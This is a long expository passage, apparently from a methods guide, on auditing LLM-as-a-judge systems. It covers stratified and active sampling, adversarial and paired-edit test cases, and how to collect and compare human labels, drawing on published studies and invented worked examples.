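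The gain can be larger in other settings. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation each had about 91% of the squared error of a simple random sample, while an approximate Neyman rule had about 84%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal allocation saves the most human reviews when the judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. To plan for this, an auditor needs to know which strata those are, which is part of what the audit is meant to find out.

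A pilot can supply the missing information. The procedure in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* draws ten outputs from every stratum, estimates how much each stratum varies, and divides the remaining labels accordingly. Ten identical results would give an estimated variation of zero and leave the stratum with few or no further labels, so the procedure adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot. Ten successes out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of zero. However, when Liu and colleagues reused pilot labels in the final estimate, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

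All of these refinements are meant to improve the pooled figure, but an audit by category needs precise figures for each category. In the invented example, equal allocation widens the margin on the overall gap by only 0.3 points and cuts the margin on the medical gap from 18 points to 8. It's a sensible default when every category matters about equally.

When errors in one category do more harm, the auditor can give every category a minimum number of answers and add the rest to that one. In the last row, each category gets the 77 answers that a 10-point margin requires at 20% disagreement, and medical advice also gets the 92 left over. This widens the margin on the code gap from about 6 points to 7, which is a small loss of precision if a bad medical answer can injure someone. Lee and colleagues allocate calibration labels for a different purpose, to correct the judge's overall score.

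### Why human-failed answers are the scarce ones

The judge can give a false pass only to an answer that people fail, so how precisely a random sample from one category measures the judge's specificity depends on the number of human-failed answers in it, not on the total number graded. To estimate a specificity of 0.55 to within 10 points, the team needs about 95 human-failed answers. At the current failure rate of 40%, that means grading about 240 medical answers. If the assistant improved until people failed only 7%, the team would need to grade about 1,360, more than the assistant produces in a month.

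As the assistant improves in a category, it produces fewer bad answers, so it becomes harder to learn whether the judge would notice one. A perfect record on a few cases is weak evidence. If a sample has ten answers that human assessors failed and the judge catches all ten, the judge could still pass one bad answer in four (the upper 95% confidence limit on the share it passes is 26%).

### Drawing on the judge's verdict

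The judge's verdicts are available before people grade any answers, so the auditor can use them to split each category again, into answers the judge passed and answers it failed. In the invented month, the judge passed 760 of the 1,000 medical answers and failed 240. People would fail about 24% of the answers the judge passed and 92% of those it failed.

Suppose the team grades 100 medical answers and chooses how many come from each group:

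| Judge-passed / judge-failed answers graded | Human-failed answers found | False passes found | Specificity without weights | Specificity with weights | Margin with weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 / 24 (proportional) | 40 | 18 | 55% | 55% | ±10 |
| 50 / 50 | 58 | 12 | 79% | 55% | ±12 |
| 90 / 10 | 30 | 21 | 30% | 55% | ±10 |

The unweighted column is misleading because half-and-half sampling overrepresents the bad answers that the judge caught, which makes a poor judge look decent. To remove this bias, the auditor gives each judge-passed answer a weight of 760 / 50, or 15.2, and each judge-failed answer a weight of 240 / 50, or 4.8. The weighted counts are 180 bad answers passed and 220 caught, so the judge catches an estimated 55% of bad answers (220 / 400).

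Even the proportional draw has a margin of ±10 points, compared with ±15 for a plain random sample of 100 medical answers. The margin is smaller because the team already knows the judge's exact pass rate for the month and does not need to estimate it from the sample.

The half-and-half draw finds the most human-failed answers but gives the least precise estimate. Once the auditor uses the judge's verdicts in this way, the main uncertainty is how many judge-passed answers people would reject, and the auditor can reduce it only by grading those answers. A team that wants examples of false passes should also favour judge-passed answers, but it should still grade some judge-failed ones, or it will learn nothing about false fails. The mistreatment study's main check had a similar gap. It covered only messages that an automatic detector had flagged, so it could not show how much mistreatment the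 detectors missed. A person read 29 unflagged messages and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%).

When a judge gives scores, the strata can be finer. Liu and colleagues tested this with two LLM judges on three sets of human preferences between pairs of responses. They divided the items into ten bands by judge score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Without the bands, the squared error of the estimated human average was 7% to 62% higher for the same number of labels. Too many bands can increase the error, however. In one test with 100 labels, the error was higher with 40 strata than with 20, and 30 of the 40 strata received only two labels each. For an audit by category, it is reasonable to fix the number of labels for each category first, then divide the category into a few score bands and sample each in proportion to its size. The assessors should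 not see the verdict or score that placed an answer in its stratum.

### Sampling where the judge is uncertain

If a judge reports how confident it is, an auditor might spend more labels on the answers about which it is unsure. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a general version of this idea for any predictive model. Applied to an LLM judge, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, each output contributes

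judge's verdict + (human verdict − judge's verdict) / inclusion probability

if a person grades it, and only the judge's verdict if nobody does. The average over all outputs is an unbiased estimate of the human pass rate, whatever the quality of the judge. The estimate is most precise when the inclusion probability is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error. Zrnic and Candès compared this rule with uniform sampling that used the same model's predictions. It needed 20% to 25% fewer labels for equally narrow intervals in an opinion survey and a study of proteins, and over 60% fewer in an analysis of census data.

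The rule is risky when the judge is confident but wrong. When such a judge passes a bad answer that has a 2% chance of selection, that answer counts as 50 false passes if it is sampled. If it isn't, the sample may contain no sign of the problem. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling, so that every item keeps a reasonable chance of selection.

Liu and colleagues found that setting the number of labels in each score band by the automatic scorer's own uncertainty can increase squared error relative to proportional sampling. With the two LLM judges, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 4% rise. With an older automatic scorer, which checks whether cited evidence supports an answer, it ranged from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise across 19 systems. In the worst case, the scorer's uncertainty about the top band was close to zero, so that band got five labels instead of 25,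 although people accepted only 77% of the answers in it.

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) studies the sequential version of the method, which considers items one at a time and retrains the predictive model as labels arrive. Its main theorem covers rules that set the chance of a human label from past items alone, without looking at the current one. Such a rule can't tell a doubtful item from an easy one, so the best it can do is keep to the highest constant rate the budget allows. Uncertainty sampling does look at the current item, so the theorem does not rule out a benefit from it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it cites the paper as proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is "asymptotically no better than a fixed budget" for this estimator, meaning no better in the long run than asking for labels at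 a constant rate.

Their experiments are more directly relevant to uncertainty sampling. On three real datasets and one synthetic one, a rule that soon settled at the constant rate gave intervals about as narrow as those from the uncertainty-based mixture, and slightly narrower in two cases. Both did better than a baseline that sampled uniformly and never retrained its model. This suggests that much of the gain in the sequential setting comes from retraining and little from the choice of items. A judge has to stay fixed during an audit, so an auditor cannot benefit from retraining. Zrnic and Candès report savings with fixed models, which is closer to an auditor's situation, but none of those models was an LLM judge. The survey and census analyses used conventional predictors trained for the task, and the protein study used AlphaFold's existing predictions of protein structures. The confidence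 of such models may predict their errors better than an LLM judge's confidence does.

How much active sampling appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. When Liu and colleagues tested a more cautious form of active sampling on the 19 systems, it beat its own uniform version for 18 but plain proportional sampling within score bands for only four.

Sampling the outputs the judge is least certain about can also weaken an audit by category. The judge may well be confident in the verdicts that people systematically disagree with, and this method samples those verdicts least. Auditors who still want to use uncertainty should apply it separately within each category, set a minimum inclusion probability, and record the probability for every output. Outputs picked by hand because the judge and assessors seem likely to disagree on them have no known inclusion probability, so they belong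 in a separate adversarial set.

### When the sample is whatever came first

Random selection takes one extra step, and auditors sometimes skip it. When Zeng and colleagues checked their LLM judge, one of the three researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's labels. The items were the first rows of each file, so they were a convenience sample (a sample of whatever is easiest to reach).

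One file held the matches from the eight abuse categories, sorted by category. A person reviewed the first 55 rows, which were all profanity, and agreed with the LLM judge on 90.9% of them (kappa 0.62). Nobody checked the judge on the other seven categories. These include jailbreak attempts and sexual coercion, which the study ranks as the two most common kinds of mistreatment after using the judge's verdicts to adjust for false matches.

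A second file had a less obvious problem. It contained messages that a content filter had flagged but the word patterns had not, and the judge had to decide whether each was aimed at the assistant. The person and the judge agreed on all of the first 22 messages, but five of those (23%) were aimed at the assistant, compared with 8.1% in the whole file. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so agreement on these 22 is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

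Zeng and colleagues state which categories went unchecked, test whether the second group was typical, and call for a wider audit with a second assessor. Readers can therefore tell that the 90.9% applies only to profanity.

Shuffling the first file within each category and taking about seven rows from each would have required no extra labels. Seven rows are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they can expose a serious fault. If the judge were wrong on a third of the items in a category, seven random rows would include at least one error 94% of the time.

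Repeated texts can make the usual margins of error too narrow, even in a random sample. The jailbreak patterns matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, because many users paste the same template. A random sample of 80 matches can therefore contain far fewer than 80 different texts. An auditor can group identical texts before drawing the sample, grade each selected text once, and weight it by the number of times it occurs.

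## Adding adversarial cases chosen for disagreement

A random sample mostly contains the kinds of output that an assistant produces often. Suppose two of the 1,000 medical answers in the invented month recommend a dangerous dose. A random sample of 100 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and a single example would reveal little about how the judge handles such answers. Yet if the judge wrongly passes even one, someone could be injured. A random sample also cannot contain outputs the assistant has not yet produced, such as advice about a drug that goes on sale next month.

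An adversarial set helps fill this gap. The auditor chooses or builds its items because the judge and human assessors seem likely to disagree on them. The set needs good outputs as well as bad ones, because bad outputs can reveal only false passes, and the invented judge's main problem with creative writing is false fails. People may also try to manipulate a judge, which calls for a separate security test.

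### Cases written by experts

An expert can write an answer that is good except for one known fault. For medical advice, a pharmacist might write a clear, friendly reply that recommends ibuprofen to a user who has mentioned taking warfarin, a blood thinner. This answer should fail because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A second version that warns against ibuprofen and suggests a safer painkiller should pass.

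Such cases are precise, but they take up an expert's time and cover only the faults the expert thinks of. User complaints and records of past incidents can suggest other faults.

### Synthetic cases near the boundary

A language model can write cases much more cheaply than a person can. Most judges will catch obvious failures, so the auditor needs outputs close to the line between pass and fail. For example, if the rubric requires a medical answer to explain when to see a doctor, a model could write one that only suggests "getting help if things get worse", which assessors might or might not accept.

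Two public test sets show how to produce many difficult cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of outputs where one output follows the user's instruction and the other does not. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing datasets. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the output that ignores the instruction tends to look better.

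For the largest adversarial group, the team matched each instruction with a similar but different one from the same dataset. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a usually more polished answer to the similar one, so a judge swayed by polish will pick the answer to the wrong question. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or an attractive but unhelpful answer, and the researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand. Most of GPT-4's attempts at an attractive bad answer were correct or obviously wrong, which suggests near-boundary cases are hard to produce on request.

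The team then showed each candidate pair, in both orders, to four judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose the right output in 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of adversarial ones. The best prompt, which gave GPT-4 some rules and had it write its own criteria and reference answer first, raised these figures to 96.0% and 82.8%. With the same rules, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its adversarial score from 80.8% to 76.6%, and Zeng, Yu and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favoured superficial quality.

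Judges based on ChatGPT scored at or below chance on the adversarial pairs, but their low scores were partly a result of the filter, which had selected pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. An auditor who kept only the cases that the audited judge got wrong would find a 100% error rate for any judge. It's better to filter with a different model or not to filter.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used questions with known answers, drawn from exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. They reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Since the same model wrote both answers,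 their style gives a judge little indication of which is correct.

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 64.3%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, in 80.9%. These scores are not comparable with LLMBar's, because LLMBar averages a judge's accuracy over the two orders of presentation, while JudgeBench counts a pair as wrong if the judge picks a different answer when the order is reversed. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 50% on LLMBar and 25% on JudgeBench.

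The model that writes the cases can change the results. When Tan and colleagues built new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 judges on synthetic conversations, found the opposite effect. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the conversations, it rose from 11th to third as a judge, and GPT-5.5 dropped from second to seventh. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed.

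The two results may differ because JudgeBench keeps only questions that are hard for its generator, which puts the generator at a disadvantage as a judge. *RankJudge* may not put its generator at this disadvantage. Either way, the auditor should avoid using the audited judge to write the test cases, or should use two generators and report the results separately.

### Where current judges stand on these sets

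Recent evidence is patchy and partly concerns small models. *VERA* (2026), a method that periodically adapts a judge, reached 65.0% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.6% for the stronger baseline. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it reached 70.2%, compared with 57.1%. Both VERA scores are below GPT-4's score with a plain prompt in 2023, so polished wrong answers are still likely to mislead a small judge chosen to save money.

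Large judges have probably improved much more. On JudgeBench, o3-mini already scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o. Human adjudicators also sided with GPT-6 Astra on most of the disputed JudgeBench items in the JEV comparison described earlier, but results on the disputed items do not give an overall score.

A high score on a public set is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge may have seen the items in training. Tan and colleagues suspect this is why the best models scored up to 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, an older test set. An auditor can borrow the methods of LLMBar and JudgeBench but should build new cases from the assistant's own tasks and keep them private.

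### Paired edits

A paired edit changes one feature of an output and leaves the rest alone. Changing "one tablet every eight hours" to "eight tablets every hour" barely affects the length, tone or vocabulary of a medical answer, but it makes safe advice dangerous, so the verdict should change from pass to fail. If the auditor instead gives the safe answer headings and a more confident tone without changing the advice, the verdict should stay the same unless the rubric grades style. Running the judge several times on each version separates the effect of the edit from the judge's variation between runs.

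Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, tested judges with cruder edits. AI systems had answered questions about a text using only that text, and three LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. The organisers then shuffled the words of some answers and replaced others with answers to different questions. They also altered questions by shuffling their words or replacing them, and sometimes swapped the source text for an unrelated one.

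| Items | Gemma-3-27b | Mistral-7b | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.9 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Answer's words shuffled, or source text swapped | 32.9 | 55.4 | 13.3 |
| Question altered or answer swapped, first test | 59.4 | 57.7 | 26.4 |
| Question altered or answer swapped, second test | 67.4 | 58.8 | 49.4 |

One of the last two rows covers altered questions and the other swapped answers, but the overview's text contradicts its table captions about which is which.

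Šindelář and Bojar expected the altered items to score close to zero, but Mistral-7b's average scores fell by only 4 to 7 points. Its individual scores vary about as much as a 0–100 scale allows for such averages, so nearly all must be close to 0 or 100. It therefore gave nearly full marks to more than half of the items with scrambled answers or the wrong source text. Scores from Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano fell sharply on these items but much less on at least one of the other alterations. All three models are small by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how a leading judge would do.

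The test also included correct answers, which revealed a weakness that spoiled answers alone would not have shown. In one set of fact-checking questions, GPT-4.1-nano gave the reference answers an average score of 45, compared with 78 for the AI systems' answers.

### Real outputs on which judges split

If several judges have graded the same real outputs, the auditor can look for the ones they disagreed on. For example, two judges might pass an answer that tells someone with a mild head injury to sleep it off, while a third fails it. These cases take little work to find, and unlike synthetic ones, they are certain to be realistic.

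*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use outside tools, has suitable data for finding cases where judges disagree. Three judges scored every tested model on the same 1,000 tasks. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 65.4% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.9% and GPT-5.4 passed 62.3%. The 3.1-point difference between Gemini and GPT-5.4 means they disagreed on at least 31 tasks per model, on average. The true number could be much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the pass rates.

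However, disagreement between judges does not reliably identify faulty items. In the ELOQUENT tests, Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano placed 82% of the AI systems' ordinary answers in the same third of the scale. Agreement fell to 65% for swapped answers but was 85% when the question's words were shuffled, so selecting items where the judges disagreed would have missed most of the shuffled questions.

Judges can also all get the same item wrong. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three datasets of 1,000 items each. In the first two, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item was labeled by 100 people, and the most common label was the reference. All 32 judges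 disagreed with the reference on 38, 8 and 4 items in the three datasets, respectively. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the expected number of such items would have been far below one in each dataset.

The four items from the third dataset have only two possible labels, so all the judges must have given the same wrong one, and no search for disagreement between judges could find these items. The other 46 items have three possible labels, so some judges may have chosen one wrong label while the rest chose the other. To find such a split, a search would have to compare the labels themselves, not just which judges were right. People may also have been divided on some of the 46, since the most common label need not have a majority.

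A panel's size can therefore be misleading. Li, Yu and Li use a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The 32 judges were equivalent to 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes on the three datasets. The first figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.49, since 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.49) is roughly 2.

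Searching for cases that split the judges works better when the judges make different mistakes, and such judges are often not the most accurate. On one dataset, replacing two of the five most accurate judges with the models ranked 30th and 32nd raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 56%. The panel's accuracy also rose by a quarter of a point, although the study chose and tested the panel on the same items. Taking at most one judge from each company helped little or not at all.

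A random sample can include items that every judge gets wrong, but it probably won't if they are rare. Drawing 100 of the 1,000 items in the third dataset at random would give a 34% chance of including at least one of the four.

### Why people must label every case

The intended verdict for a case may be wrong, whether a person or a program built the case. In one ELOQUENT item, the organisers attached a question about producing insulin to a text about a Czech political party. GPT-4.1-nano replied that the text did not contain the answer, and Gemma gave the reply 100. An automatic test set to require a low score would have counted this as an error, although the reply was right. Another system explained how bacteria produce insulin, which the text did not mention, and Gemma gave it 95. That score was a mistake because the task required answers based on the text. An item with a shuffled question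 can also deserve a high score if the question is still understandable.

Answer keys can cause similar problems. While building JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that the automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of their formatting. They had a second model check the answers and removed any on which the two disagreed. Without this step, a judge could have lost points for recognising a correct answer.

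Careful construction reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Every pair in LLMBar was examined, and two colleagues who had not built the set then compared the outputs in a sample of 60 adversarial pairs. They chose the same output in 57. At that rate, about 16 of the 319 adversarial pairs would be open to dispute.

The auditor should record the intended verdict for each case and hide it from the assessors, who grade the case under the judge's rubric. If the assessors agree with each other but not with the intended verdict, their label becomes the reference label. If they are split, the case should not count as an error by the judge. The auditor should report how many intended verdicts changed, since a large number is a sign that the method used to construct the cases is unreliable.

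Human labels are not enough when errors are hard for people to spot. Tan and colleagues consider non-expert assessors unreliable on the kind of errors in JudgeBench, so for such items the auditor should use qualified assessors and keep the answer key as a separate check.

### Keeping the results apart from the random sample

In the invented audit, 18 of the 100 random medical answers are false passes. Suppose the auditor adds 60 adversarial medical answers and finds 39 false passes among them. Together, the two groups have 57 false passes in 160 answers, or 36%. This figure does not estimate the rate of false passes among the assistant's medical answers, because it depends on how many adversarial cases the auditor chose to add. If the same share of adversarial cases were false passes, adding 20 would have given 26%, and adding 300 would have given 53%.

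Weighting cannot correct the merged figure, because a test case that a pharmacist wrote does not represent any of the month's traffic. Real outputs on which judges disagree can be an exception. If the auditor treats outputs with and without disagreement as two strata and samples randomly from both, the results belong in the random audit sample.

The 18% and 65% rates are not directly comparable because the two groups contain different shares of bad answers. People failed 40 of the random answers, and the judge passed 18 of those 40, or 45%. If people failed all 60 adversarial answers, the comparable figure is 65%, so the judge does worse on the adversarial cases by 20 points rather than 47.

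The adversarial result is still useful by itself because it identifies faults that the judge misses and lets a team compare two judges or two prompts on the same difficult cases. The auditor should record the source of each case, since 39 false passes mostly from one kind of edit suggest a narrower problem than 39 spread across all four sources. If the team revises the judge's prompt after studying these cases, it needs new cases to test whether the revision generalizes.

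To estimate how much a fault affects the judge's scores, the auditor also needs to know how common it is. If 1% of real medical answers have faults like those in the adversarial set, and the judge passes 65% of those faulty answers, it would wrongly pass six or seven of the 1,000 medical answers in the invented month. The effect on the assistant's score would be small, but six or seven users could still receive harmful advice.

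## Collecting the human judgments

The judge has graded both the random audit sample and the adversarial set. People still have to grade them, and how they do it affects every gap the auditor calculates. A clinician who reads only the last message of a conversation, or who can see that the judge passed the answer, may give a different verdict from one who reads the whole conversation without seeing the judge's verdict.

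### The labelling protocol

Assessors should apply the judge's rubric to the same material the judge received. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had professional scriptwriters write several hundred conversations, then had AI models propose alternative turns. Five people compared each AI turn with the scriptwriter's. The paper describes its LLM judges as reference-free, meaning they graded without an example answer to compare against. If the judges never saw the scriptwriter's turn, some of their disagreement with people came from missing information rather than poor judgment.

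The assessors and the LLM judge must use the same criteria, definitions and scale, but their instructions need not be worded identically. Subasic and colleagues found that LLM judges did worse with the assessors' own prompts than with prompts written separately for the judges. An auditor should not rewrite a working judge's prompt to match the assessors' form, because the audit would then test a different judge.

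A pilot can reveal faults in the rubric. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether AI models refuse to help with research misconduct. Its judge's rubric counts a response as a refusal only if it gives no useful guidance for the misconduct, yet the lowest grade for refusal quality is for refusals that still give actionable help. A response that objects and then explains what to do therefore fits both "compliance" and "refusal". The judge gave fewer than 0.3% of refusals the lowest grade, perhaps because it counted most such responses as compliance, but a person could reasonably count them as refusals. Assessors who grade 20 or 30 practice outputs and compare their reasons will probably notice such a conflict.

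During the main labelling, assessors should work alone, without seeing the judge's verdict, the name of the system that wrote the output, or the intended verdict of an adversarial case. Each assessor should get the outputs in a different random order, with categories and both sets mixed together. If everyone graded the medical answers last, the effect of tiredness could be mistaken for a difference between categories. Order can also reveal who or what wrote an output. Subasic and colleagues did not tell assessors which turn a person had written, but they describe the scriptwriter's turn as Option A and the AI's as Option B, so an assessor who noticed the pattern could have worked out which was which.

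In every category, at least two people should grade some of the same outputs. If the team can collect 100 human verdicts per category, one person could grade 80 outputs and a second could regrade 20 of them. If the judge and the first person disagree on 20% of outputs, grading 80 outputs instead of 100 increases the margin of error on the judge's signed gap from about 9 points to 10. The estimate of human agreement is much less precise, with a margin of about ±14 points if the two people agree on 88% of the regraded outputs. Every assessor should also work on several categories. Otherwise the team can't tell a strict assessor from a difficult category, as with the single Swahili assessor described earlier.

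Some categories need expert assessors. A layperson can judge whether a story follows its prompt but may not know that two medicines are dangerous together. Experts can still disagree, as the two clinicians did in the first section's medical study.

The team should also decide in advance what happens when assessors disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers compared each pair of AI responses. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so the rule for splits determined many of the labels. Experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs when a split counted as a tie, but on 29.8% when a split went to the first response if either person had preferred it.

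For pass/fail verdicts, it is safer to have a third assessor judge the outputs on which the first two disagreed, without seeing their verdicts or the LLM judge's, and to take the majority. The third assessor should also get some outputs on which the first two agreed, so that they can't assume every output they receive is disputed. The team should keep every verdict, because the majority label alone does not show how much the assessors disagreed.

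### Why confirming the judge's verdict is weaker

Showing people the judge's verdict and asking whether they agree is quicker than having them label answers independently, but it measures whether they find the verdict acceptable, rather than which verdict they would have given. Suppose a clinician could defend either verdict on 20 of the 100 invented medical answers, and the judge passed all 20. Labelling independently, the clinician fails 16 of them, which gives 16 false passes. Shown the judge's passes, the same clinician, being just as careful, might accept all 20, which would give none. People may also anchor on a verdict they have seen, especially if a fluent explanation comes with it.

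Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe Brain Researcher, a system that governs how AI agents analyse brain scans. LLM judges scored its benchmarks, and the team checked a random 20% of the results (272 items). They adjudicated each item "by hand against the recorded automated verdict", and their table lists the items as "confirmed" or "to review". This wording suggests the checker could see the judge's verdict.

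The checker agreed with the recorded verdicts on 96% of the items, with a kappa of 0.94. Most of the items (245) concerned whether a cited source supported a claim, and the checker confirmed the verdict on 234 of these. But three LLM judges that graded the answers produced with Brain Researcher agreed only moderately on whether a source fully supported a claim. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two graders, was 0.50. One judge found full support for 31% of the claims, and the other two for 21% and 22%. Given this disagreement, a checker who had not seen the recorded verdicts would probably have disagreed with them more than one time in 20.

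The judge was too strict in nine of the 11 discrepancies, so Chen and colleagues conclude that their reported gains are conservative. That follows only if the checker noticed overly generous verdicts as readily as overly strict ones. They warn that an approving label could discourage inspection. In one of their studies, the automated review let through a scoring rule that ignored the direction of an effect, and a person found the error by reading the code and outputs.

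An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless you know how the human scores were collected. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied ways to control the tone and topic of text from diffusion language models. Their LLM judge agreed with the human consensus on 73% of fluency scores, on a five-point scale. That would be excellent if two people scoring independently also agreed on 73%, but much less impressive if the assessors had seen the judge's scores first. The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale, which matters little in this study because Zhou and colleagues use the scores mainly to reject badly damaged text.

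Showing people the judge's verdict can still be useful once their independent labels are final, because it may reveal a fault they missed. The auditor should record any change of mind as a separate label and calculate the gaps from the original labels.

### The human baseline in each category

The human baseline helps an auditor tell a weak judge from a difficult category. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote each misconduct request in four ways, from most overt to most covert, and added a benign version. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five versions, using the same decision rubric as the LLM judges. Three of the responses were failed generations, which left 997.

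The second and fourth columns of figures below come from the published counts. When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no verdict, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so we can calculate the average agreement between two people. The last column gives the lowest and highest possible agreement between a single assessor and the main judge, GPT-5.5.

| Framing | All three people agree | Two people agree, on average | GPT-5.5 agrees with the majority | GPT-5.5 agrees with one person (possible range) |
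|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 80.7–89.0% |
| Overt | 92.5% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 90.5–95.2% |
| Covert | 77.2% | 84.8% | 77.7% | 70.1–84.9% |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 94.5–96.8% |
| Benign | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.3–99.0% |

Agreement was lowest for covert requests, both among people and between people and the judge. The judge's 77.7% is therefore not enough to show that it is worse than a person there, because people also found these responses hard to classify. (Fleiss' kappa among people was slightly lower for the most overt requests, at 0.618 compared with 0.657, probably because kappa tends to fall when one label dominates.)

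A fair comparison is between the judge's agreement with individual assessors and the assessors' agreement with each other. A majority label reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a judge can agree with it more often than with any single assessor. On covert requests, this comparison does not show that the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. Assessors split on 45 responses, and GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority on 44. It could match the human baseline only if virtually all of those 44 were among the 45 split responses. If it had disagreed with the majority on half of the split responses, it would also have contradicted a unanimous panel about 21 times.

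GPT-5.5 and the second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with each other on 92.4% of all covert responses, but each agreed with the human majority on only about 77% of those in the human audit. This is another sign of a systematic difference, because the two judges seem to share an interpretation of these responses that people don't. The published agreement rates don't show whether the judges are more lenient or stricter than people.

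The baseline also varies from item to item within a category. Subasic and colleagues grouped their items by how many of the five assessors chose the winning score and measured how often an LLM judge gave that score. All five assessors agreed on about a quarter of the items.

| Human agreement | Human figure | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
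| Three or four of five | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The judge did better where people agreed. The human figure appears to be the average share of assessors who chose the winning score. If so, the five-point judge still fell further behind people as their agreement rose, from 13 points behind on the most divided items to 37 points behind on the unanimous ones. Human disagreement can't explain the judge's shortfall on unanimous items, though a missing reference answer might. The best place for an auditor to start looking for real errors is the outputs where the judge's score differs from a unanimous panel's.

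### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a human baseline into a formal test. It asks whether a model could take the place of an assessor chosen from the group, and it needs at least three assessors. For pass/fail verdicts it works as follows:

1. Leave out one assessor. On each item, count how many of the remaining assessors agree with the judge, and how many agree with the person left out.
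2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the time and money that a judge saves.
4. Repeat the test for every assessor, with a correction for running several tests.
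5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of assessors against whom the judge succeeds. The judge passes if the rate is at least 50%.

Suppose three clinicians grade the 100 invented medical answers. They are unanimous on 82, and each is outvoted on six. As before, the judge contradicts the majority on 20 answers. The clinicians are unanimous on 14 of these, and the other six include two on which each clinician is outvoted. If the auditor leaves out clinician A and compares both A and the judge with the other two clinicians, the judge does worse than A on 14 answers, better on four, and equally well on 82. The judge is therefore at least as good as A on 86% of the answers, and A is at least as good as the judge on 96%, a difference of 10 points with a standard error of about 4. Leaving out either of the other clinicians gives the same result.

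Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, because experts are expensive, and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers. This judge succeeds against all three clinicians at ε = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.009 each time), so it passes with a winning rate of 100%, but it succeeds against none of them at ε = 0.1.

This is the same judge that passes almost half of the bad medical answers. The test can miss that because it counts how often the judge disagrees with people but ignores the direction of the disagreement. Ten false passes and ten false fails could give the same result as 18 false passes and two false fails. The suggested margin is also widest for expert work, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm. With 30 answers and the same rates, the judge would fail even at the wider margin, but only because the sample was small. An auditor can fix the margin for each category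 in advance and use the test to supplement the signed gap, but not to replace it.

### Outputs with more than one defensible verdict

Sometimes a rubric allows two answers, so a disagreement between assessors isn't always a problem to resolve. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such grading tasks indeterminate. For instance, people may reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful or whether a remark is toxic in a given culture.

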